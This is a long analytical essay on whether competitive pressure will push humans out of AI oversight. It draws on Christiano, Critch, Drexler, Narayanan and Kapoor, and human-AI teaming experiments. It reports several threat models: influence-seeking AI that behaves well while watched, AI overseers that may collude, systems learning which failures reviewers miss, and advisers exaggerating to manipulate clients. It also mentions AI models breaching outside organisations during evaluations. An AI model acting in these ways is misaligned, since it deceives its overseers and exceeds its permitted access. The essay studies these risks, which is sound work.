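The model also assumes a single prize that one team wins once, whereas companies sell AI year after year and can lose future customers through an accident. It treats every precaution as a delay. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is strongest for careless errors, because a company can't sell an agent that keeps deleting its customers' files. It is weaker for rare disasters, which customers may not anticipate.

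### Many firms and no finish line

The race ends when someone wins it, but in two later arguments people lose control in an economy where many firms and states use AI and nobody wins outright.

In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A machine can learn to persuade by trying many methods and counting votes. Trial and error doesn't help with the second task, because nobody can measure whether Bob has reached a good decision. Organisations therefore pursue measurable substitutes for what they want, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and AI makes them much better at hitting those targets.

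For a while, people notice when a number stops tracking what they care about, and they correct it. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to do this, and machines that optimize for a number take over the correcting too. A reviewer could keep approving the results throughout, because they would look good by the measure in use. Christiano expects that some states may really slow down but will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

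Christiano's essay also gives a reason for removing people besides saving time. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well while their trainers are watching. Overseers can catch these systems only by outthinking them. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, oversight will therefore have to be automated, and the automated overseers may also seek influence. Christiano thinks a catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or some other shock, when many automated systems fail together and people can no longer manage without them.

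Going back may be impossible before then. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, the workers together could stop them from going back, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI workers included, would not want to go back.

Christiano is describing what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, but says he doesn't know how often training would produce it. His claim about states that slow down is a single sentence without figures. The claim would hold for a state that slowed its whole economy to a human pace. A state that required human approval only for releasing dangerous systems or launching weapons might lose very little, because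 h would be tiny across the whole economy.

Andrew Critch is interested in how the change could happen without anyone deciding on it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about what he calls the production web:

1. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their job.
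2. Companies that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The most automated companies complete deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another.
4. Waiting for banks run by people becomes a waste of time, so these companies switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators with few records to audit.
5. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

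In the end the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. In the third version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The outcome is the same in all three versions, although the order of events differs. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. On this view, persuading one company to keep its reviewers won't change much, because the others will still be under pressure to produce.

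The ten-hour job helps explain the third and fourth steps. Suppose a deal needs an hour from a manager at each of two companies, and AI does everything else almost instantly. If one company removes its manager, the deal takes an hour instead of two, because the partner's manager still needs an hour. To go faster, the company has to find a partner that has removed its manager too. So once some companies have removed their people, those that keep theirs lose business as well as time.

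The end of Critch's story is much less convincing than the beginning. The companies in the story pursue production for its own sake, but shareholders might instead have AI managers that serve them faithfully. Faithful managers could still drop the checks. An automated chief executive might meet its board every week until the board noticed that the company was losing deals because of the meetings and told the AI to stop consulting it. The company would then drift away from what the board wanted, although its AI had never disobeyed an instruction. It is harder to see why the owners of extremely rich companies would let them destroy the water supply, since protecting it would cost the owners only a small part of their wealth. In the third version, Critch answers that governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war, but this assumes that nobody acted earlier.

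Critch believes the problem is tractable and recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He also cites policy research showing that industries have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards, so competition doesn't always lower them.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that these institutions serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most production is by people and for people.

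If AI does the work better, the second reason weakens, and citizens have less bargaining power even though they still vote. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less to lose by neglecting its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and need little from their people. An automated army also removes the protection of having soldiers who might refuse an order, as Mumford feared automation would.

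Competition pushes both companies and countries to remove people from the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. They also expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that give more power to AI. Once a task looks likely to be automated, fewer people train for it and fewer firms pay for the training, so a company that later wants a human check might not find anyone able to do it.

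Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax automated companies and share the money out, may only move the problem. The state would no longer depend on its citizens, who would live on its payments. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

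Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs a much stronger assumption than Gwern's. Gwern's argument only requires AI to be good enough to replace an overseer in one process, while theirs requires it to become the more competitive choice in almost every role in society. They also predict that companies with strict oversight will lose business, but offer no measurement of how much. Norway is an exception to their comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state still needs its people can outlast that need.

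Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they were used. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. This is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' account, but they do explain that opposition might fail because states with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down. That explanation works best late in the process. Early on, workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, so resistance is most likely to succeed while the danger is still hard to see.

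Jedlička also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The same could happen to human review. Suppose a firm would gain only $500,000 by dropping review while its rival keeps it, but would lose $2 million by being the last to keep it. The expected cost of accidents from dropping review is still $1 million. If a firm expects its rival to keep its reviewers, it does better to keep its own, because dropping them would leave it $500,000 worse off. If it expects the rival to drop them, it does better to drop its own and lose $1 million instead of $2 million. Two such firms could settle either way, and if both came to believe that competition was bound to remove their reviewers, both would drop them for that reason alone.

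## The case that people will keep the decisions that matter

A firm that fears being the last to keep its reviewers assumes that keeping people in charge slows work a lot. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler disputes this for the decisions with the most at stake. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each focused on a task such as translating text, designing an engine or testing a new algorithm. Together they could provide very general abilities, including developing new services, without any single machine pursuing broad goals of its own.

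If Drexler is right, people will hand over work task by task, so they can give some decisions to AI and keep others.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Tactical decisions are fast choices made during an action, such as when to brake or which order to place, while strategic decisions are slower choices of aims and plans. Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand many tactical decisions to AI. Machines already respond faster than people when they control vehicles or launch defensive missiles, and a trader who doesn't use them may lose money to one who does. Drexler and Gwern therefore agree about trading.

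A strategic plan guides action for months or years, so Drexler argues that its quality matters more than how quickly somebody chooses it. He gives no figures, but a simple model shows how much the length of the plan matters. Suppose a plan is worth the same amount on each day of its useful life of L days, and nothing useful happens during the d days that a person takes to choose it. If the person's involvement makes the plan better by a fraction q, waiting pays when

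(L − d)(1 + q) > L, which means q > d / (L − d)

| Useful life of the plan | Time the person takes | Improvement that justifies the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1 day | 0.05% |
| 90 days | 1 day | 1.1% |
| One week | 1 day | 17% |
| Two days | 1 day | 100% |

Most organisations keep following their old plan while they choose a new one, so they usually lose less than this by waiting.

Drexler's central point is that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person doesn't have to find the plan alone. Finding and comparing the options is most of the work, and AI can do it at its own speed. He would drop an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. An energy company might then see a cheap plan with a higher risk of accidents and a safer, more expensive one, but never a plan that was both riskier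 and more expensive. The choice between the two depends on how much the company's leaders, or the public, care about safety.

A strategy that people develop slowly can also include fast action. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, an airline's managers could spend weeks in the spring deciding that if a storm closes its main airport, its software may rebook passengers and spend up to $2 million without asking anyone. The software could then apply that rule in seconds.

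This arrangement has people direct the AI instead of reviewing its actions, so it protects the airline only as far as its managers foresaw what could happen. Knight Capital's trading router also acted without human approval, and it had no adequate limit on what it could do. The airline's spending cap matters because it limits the loss from events that nobody foresaw. Drexler adds that leaders could approve plans with a great deal of flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. That would avoid delay, but it would give AI the most discretion where people had given it the least guidance.

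Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody removes them by force. The higher the level of the decision, he argues, the more they risk by giving it up and the less speed they gain. He makes an exception for leaders who become highly confident that AI will consistently choose what people would want. The case for keeping authority therefore weakens if AI systems build a long record of good decisions, whether or not that record covers the rare decisions that matter most.

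### Oversight outside the research loop

AI research looks like a harder case, because its results make the next round of research faster. Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. Participation means acting inside the research process, where a person can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching indicators such as information flows, computing use and the abilities of new components, so that someone can step in if necessary.

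Suppose an AI system proposes a training method, tests it, and uses what it learns to propose another, and each cycle takes an hour. If a person takes an hour to approve each test, the research runs at half speed, even with reviewers on duty day and night. If people instead watch for unexpected abilities, and review the results every month to redirect the computing budget, the cycles continue while they think. Drexler therefore concludes that research can run at full speed without people giving up the roles that matter for safety.

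He limits this claim to basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until somebody builds a product with them. Applications affect the world directly, and he expects many to need extensive human involvement.

Developers have to build that separation, though, and they can fail. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during evaluations, before those actions could count as part of a finished application. If a system under test can reach the internet, monitoring only what leaves the laboratory starts too late.

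People who monitor fast research can also fall behind it, like the reviewers with 5,000 flags in the incident that Pistillo and colleagues imagined. To keep up, according to *Part 2* of *AI and the ironies of automation*, they would have to understand AI output at superhuman speed. Drexler proposes using AI of comparable ability to criticise plans, watch actions and warn people of problems. He thinks developers can prevent such systems from colluding by giving them different knowledge and roles. This helps most when the systems make different mistakes, so Ghanem's warning about programs that learned from the same code applies too.

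Drexler reviewed much of his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and noted that AI research had not yet begun to improve itself at the pace he had considered. His claim about oversight had therefore not been tested under those conditions. Even if it is correct, it supports keeping only part of the human speed limit. Anthropic names its human review of code as a bottleneck, and that review counts as participation where the code is part of basic research. Drexler's argument would allow a company to remove the review, provided that it kept guidance and monitoring.

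### Human steps that add value

In some work, the human step is part of what makes the result worth having. In Drexler's example of engineering design, a person describes what they want, and an AI system turns the description into technical requirements, then generates, simulates and scores designs. He argues that human oversight is there to get people what they want, so finding out what they want is part of the job. An AI system could design a thousand kitchens overnight, but possibly none would suit an owner who hadn't mentioned that they cook from a wheelchair. The removal gain measures how many kitchens the process can produce, but the owner needs only one that suits them.

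Narayanan makes a related argument about software in his keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that someone can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the building, which he estimates at perhaps a third of the original work. He thinks the other two parts may be growing, as engineers spend less time building and more time directing the work.

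If people did all of the remaining two-thirds, h would be 0.67, and even an infinitely fast AI could make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. That supports Narayanan's view that AI won't quickly replace engineers. But at s = 100 the removal gain would be 67, so a company would have a strong reason to look for parts of deciding and delivering that AI could also do.

Drexler's own proposals would help the company do this. He suggests training AI on news, fiction, law and other records to predict what people will approve of, and having it ask a person when the prediction is uncertain. This would save human attention for the questions that need it, but it would also let a firm skip asking whenever its predictions seemed good enough. In time the kitchen designer might guess correctly about the wheelchair. People are secure in this role only while they know something about their wishes that the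 AI can't predict, or while the choice is valuable because they made it themselves.

Drexler doesn't claim that asking people what they want is enough, because systems that satisfy every request can still do harm. He compares such systems to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. The argument also applies much better to directing AI work than to reviewing it. A person who reads code to find a hidden security flaw isn't discovering what the customer wants, and the customer would be just as happy if a machine found it.

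### The market and self-driving cars

Firms may also keep control of their AI because losing control is bad for business. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be transformative but to spread gradually, as electricity did. They agree with Gwern about requiring a person to approve every action, writing that in most settings this either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe system.

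But they regard approving every action as only one extreme form of oversight. A firm can also audit a system before release, limit its permissions, make its actions reversible, or program it to call a person when it is uncertain. They expect firms to use such methods because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth selling. Narayanan's later keynote adds some evidence. His team found that the accuracy of leading AI models rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points. He argues that, for now, an AI agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people.

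Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the market to reward safety everywhere. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, citing American steamboats, meatpacking plants and garment factories. They say these races ended when regulation made companies bear more of the harm from poor safety. Their example of safety and commercial success going together is self-driving cars.

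| Company | Safety practices, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary openness, the best safety outcomes | Pulled ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, worse outcomes | Lost its licence; due to shut down in 2025 |
| Tesla | Aggressive; critics say it uses customers as testers | Faces lawsuits and regulators; outcome unsettled |
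| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |

Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise because it prioritized safety, according to Mind Matters (2024). Uber's self-driving accident in 2018 caused fatal injuries and Cruise's in 2023 caused life-changing ones, as Leah Brown recounts for IT Revolution. Cruise had once been worth $30 billion, according to *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. By August 2026 Waymo had more than 15 years of work and 200 million driverless miles behind it, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

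It is harder to show that safety caused the success. There are only four companies, Tesla's result is still open, and Waymo may owe part of its lead to its early start. Axios treats it as an open question whether newer rivals with better AI can catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was a cause, and say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. But a regulator took that licence away. They call the role of regulation in this industry "small but helpful", which seems too modest if one regulator's decision did so much to settle the competition. The case is better evidence that a market backed by a regulator rewards safety than that a market alone does.

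Waymo's record also has faults. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a federal investigation after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company recalled its software to fix the problem, but Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier update. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's overall record and describes a safety gap between Waymo and Cruise. The school bus incidents don't overturn that comparison, but they show that the safest company in a market can still make dangerous mistakes.

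The example also gives little reason to expect the market to keep a person in the loop. Robotaxis already carry passengers in several American cities with no safety driver, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. Waymo won by making a car that could drive safely without a person. According to Mind Matters, its remote staff usually give the car hints, rather than steer it, when it meets something unexpected and signals for help. Waymo's managers still choose where the cars may go, and they planned to open highway trips to employees before the public. This closely fits Drexler's division, in which the machine makes the tactical decisions and people make the strategic ones at their own pace.

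Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as the opposite case. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the company, which suffers at once. Customers can't punish a company for harm that nobody can trace to it, and researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Meanwhile, pressure from TikTok pushed its competitors to rely on these algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

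### Choosing from a menu

Drexler acknowledges that, under time pressure, a leader might look through a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". The leader keeps the authority, but may not understand the options well enough to use it. If an AI system narrows 1,024 possible plans to four, it has made the equivalent of eight yes-or-no choices and left the leader two. Those two may be the important ones if the four plans differ in what they sacrifice, but if all four share a flaw, the leader can't avoid it by choosing among them.

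Having the authority to decide doesn't guarantee that people will use their own judgement. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes a 2016 study in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked.

An adviser may also have a reason to mislead. Suppose a plan would earn a client $10 million, and an honest description gives it a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. If exaggeration raises the chance to 90 per cent, the expected result rises from $5 million to $9 million. An AI system trained to produce the best results would learn to exaggerate. Drexler proposes scoring the advice on the result it would produce if the client followed it. The score is then $10 million whether or not the system exaggerates, so it gains nothing by manipulating the client.

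This is a good solution where somebody can measure the result. The result of a strategy may take years to appear, and nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour the wrong advisers. If developers succeed by attracting users, they will tend to build systems whose advice is appealing, and appealing advice is often harmful. In 2023 he pointed to the value of consulting several different advisers that don't collude. A second adviser could offer a plan that the first left out, though the leader would then need time to compare the plans.

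The best reply to the objection is that Drexler proposes choosing by gut as a fallback for emergencies. Most strategic decisions leave a leader days or weeks to ask questions, demand other options and read the reasoning. It is unclear whether leaders will use that time or continue to have it.

### Less time for strategy

Faster tactics could shorten the life of a strategy. Suppose a retailer plans its product range every 90 days, and its managers take a day to choose. By the earlier formula, their involvement is worth the wait if it improves the plan by 1.1 per cent. If rivals begin to use AI to launch products every week, the plan may be out of date in seven days, and the same managers, still taking a day, would need to improve it by 17 per cent to justify the wait. In a market where plans lasted two days, strategy would have become a tactical decision, and by Drexler's argument it would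 go to AI.

Drexler replies that events demanding an entirely new large-scale strategy at superhuman speed will probably be rare, particularly for leaders who have had excellent advice beforehand. He can also point to plans that contain many prepared responses. These replies work well for a single crisis. They are weaker if the general pace of events quickens, so that no single event is extraordinary but every plan goes out of date sooner, because managers would also have to rewrite the prepared responses more often.

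Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most work doesn't require superhuman speed, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts narrowly while people keep control of the whole. Narayanan adds that many delays occur outside the computer. Developing a medical treatment often requires trials that last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people, so a drug company's strategy won't become outdated in a week, however quickly AI suggests new molecules.

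*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Both sides of this disagreement could be right about different industries. Plans in drug development and construction could stay long while those in online retail, advertising and software became much shorter. Under the model, the quantity to watch in each industry is how long plans remain useful compared with how long people need to choose them.

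### Rivals who give up control

Leaders who want to keep control may lose to rivals who don't. Drexler thinks those rivals would gain little, since AI can give the same excellent options to a leader who makes the final choice. His argument is strong when one competitor is far ahead or when a hasty strategy is very risky, but weaker in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams of nearly equal skill can win by taking slightly more risk, so a small advantage may be enough.

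Drexler's exception for leaders who are forcibly removed also matters more than his brief mention of it suggests. He has in mind leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people, which is ordinary in business, where shareholders can replace a chief executive whose insistence on making decisions costs them money. Critch's story about a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop consulting it shows how even the people at the top might give up control voluntarily. Drexler's argument therefore supports continued human authority only if the people with the final say want to use it.

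*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry. It notes that Narayanan appears to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what would then be left for human brains to do, though its author is unsure of having understood him correctly. Narayanan partly answers this in his 2026 keynote. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI does what people intend, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He says preventing it will take policy and politics, and he doesn't think success is guaranteed. This is a considerable concession, because in their essay he and Kapoor expect market forces to do most to keep people in control.

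*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a follow-up essay by the same two authors, acknowledges that many readers accept their view of AI's economic effects but not of its safety. It explains that the two views rest on different arguments, so a person can consistently accept one without the other. AI may well take decades to transform the economy, but a particular firm could still let AI set its strategy next year.

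In 2019 Drexler argued that general-purpose AI agents would offer no compelling value over a set of focused services. By 2023, because of language models, he thought such agents might be easier to build than he had expected and considered their development likely, though he still saw no good argument for preferring them. He did not revise his chapter on strategic decisions, but he wrote that he expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry people. Such a person might give a machine control of a company's strategy for a very small advantage, and more cautious rivals would then have to decide whether they could compete without doing the same.

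## Whether reviewers stay informed and still improve the result

A cautious company can afford to keep people in charge if they add more than their time costs. That depends partly on whether reviewers improve the AI system's results, and on whether they still understand the work well enough to step in when something goes wrong, as John Glenn did when he took the controls of his spacecraft. A reviewer could do one without the other. For example, someone who understands a process thoroughly may still overrule it at the wrong moments.

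### Advanced chess

In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov held the first chess game between teams of a person and a computer, according to ncase.me's *How To Become A Centaur*. Gwern describes how the person's part in this kind of chess shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program but still won games by choosing well among its suggested moves. Around 2007 this stopped working. Teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes only a click on the wrong square, that the winning team's program could exploit. People now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings.

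Human review can become harmful just because the machine has improved. Someone who can overrule a machine corrects some of its errors and adds some of their own. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in a hundred moves, and its human partner corrects five of them but spoils two good moves. The team does three moves better than the program alone. If a later program makes only two mistakes in a hundred moves, and the partner still corrects half the mistakes and spoils two good moves, the team does one move worse than the program alone.

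Gwern offers no record of games, so the date is approximate. Chess also suits machines unusually well, since its rules never change and every game has a clear result. Gwern extends the argument to aviation, where human error now causes the vast majority of accidents, and doubts that a pilot overseeing an autopilot makes flying safer on balance. The accident figures can't settle that, because they leave out flights that pilots saved. Even if pilots rescued a hundred flights for every one they crashed, human error could still account for most crashes.

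In chess, people kept the job of preparing openings, which is a form of direction. This fits Drexler's expectation that people will keep making the slow choices after machines take over the fast ones, though the role is much smaller than the one grandmasters began with.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested the same question on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, with an AI system, and how well the AI system did it alone. To compare different kinds of task, they expressed performance differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

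People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The first figure helps a firm decide whether to give its staff AI. The second is more relevant to whether it should remove its reviewers, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

The average combines two very different situations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task:

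| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Participants classifying birds knew them well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Participants judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they often overruled the AI when it was right. A firm that screens hotel reviews would raise its accuracy by 14 percentage points by giving its staff the AI, and by another four by using the AI alone.

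Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
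| People with AI, against the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The last figure in the table is the least certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone, and those experiments may differ from the others. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and describe this as a sanity check rather than a proper reliability study.

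The loss is not universal either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. In both analyses, results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

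If the pattern holds, review will become harder to defend on accuracy alone as AI improves, because AI will outperform people on more tasks. But the experiments measure ordinary performance on tasks that people and AI can each do alone. They provide little evidence about a reviewer whose job is to stop one disastrous action in 100,000, or to refuse an order that the system would carry out perfectly. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether AI helps the person.

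### Anthropic's test of research decisions

In these experiments, people mostly chose from a fixed set of answers. Anthropic tested a more open kind of judgement, deciding what to do next in a research project. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It gave various Claude models the record up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

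Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher in 51 per cent of these 129 moments, and its best model in April 2026 did so in 64 per cent. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic gives that figure for its models in general and doesn't say how the best one did.

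The two samples are biased in opposite directions, so neither shows how often a model would make the better choice over a whole project. If the best model also scored 20 per cent on the strong moments, and every moment belonged to one group or the other, the researcher would have to go astray in over two-thirds of all moments for the model to beat them more than half the time. Anthropic doesn't report the real proportion, but skilled researchers presumably go astray less often than that.

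The judge is another weakness, because it is a Claude model and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The second sample shows that the judge didn't always prefer Claude's suggestions, but it can't rule out a smaller bias. The judge also knew what had happened after the researcher's choice, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so that suggestion could look good because its flaws hadn't been found.

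Even so, a researcher who could recognise their bad moments would benefit from a second opinion that is better than theirs in most of them. The gain from working together then depends on knowing when to listen, as it did with the birds. The models also improved by 13 percentage points on this measure in five months, according to Anthropic's figures, so the researcher's advantage in the strong moments may shrink too.

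### How overseers lose touch

The experiments mostly test people who are new to a task, not reviewers who have approved an AI's work every day for a year. *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article about people who operate automated systems, describes the difficulty such reviewers face. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her central point, that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. The machine takes over the routine cases that gave the operator practice and leaves the rare, difficult ones that need the most skill.

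Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which it produces faster than anyone can read them. One resulting problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when people in the simulated fire followed a malfunctioning robot towards a blocked exit. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view is also more likely to agree with it.

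Agents often stop to ask permission, and people who approve request after request get tired and gradually stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a run of routine approvals encourages fast, automatic thinking, and that people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking when an unusual request appears.

The third problem takes longer to develop. People who leave the work to AI get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to judge the results. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Losing expertise matters because knowledge seems to make people better at using agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in around 400,000 coding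 sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

People can be busy with AI without staying informed. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and says that on those days they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. This is one person's account, but it comes from a company that has handed most of its coding to AI.

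Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor review can make the AI worse. Developers often train systems on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review less careful. A system could also learn which failures its overseer tends to miss. This can happen without anyone intending it when developers treat approval as proof of good work.

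Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and don't report an experiment of their own. Some of their evidence is preliminary, such as a finding that people who wrote essays with AI had weaker connections between parts of the brain, which isn't direct evidence about reviewing. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as its plan unfolds. The pooled experiments give the objection little support so far, since people working with AI fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by at least as much in 2026 as in 2024. But most of those participants hadn't spent years learning to work with AI, so the experiments can't rule out slow adaptation.

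### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School measured how readily people accept wrong answers from an AI assistant. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions. Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the assistant give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, at random.

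Wharton researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, against one's own intuition and reasoning. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted the AI's correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. Kyle Orland reported for Ars Technica, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, that participants across all three experiments accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time.

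Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI lowered accuracy in every condition, although time pressure and rewards changed how well people did overall. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability surrendered more often. The results for enjoyment of hard thinking and reasoning ability suggest that an organisation could choose better reviewers than the average participant.

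*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect in an experiment where participants could admit ignorance. AI advice made them less willing to do so, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A safety check depends most on unsure reviewers holding the work back or asking somebody else, which they may do less often if seeing an AI's answer makes them less willing to say that they don't know.

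The table uses the Wharton figures to estimate roughly when review is worthwhile. It assumes that reviewers reject 20 per cent of an AI's wrong outputs and 7 per cent of its right ones. It shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, and how much more harm a missed error must do than a needless rejection to justify the review.

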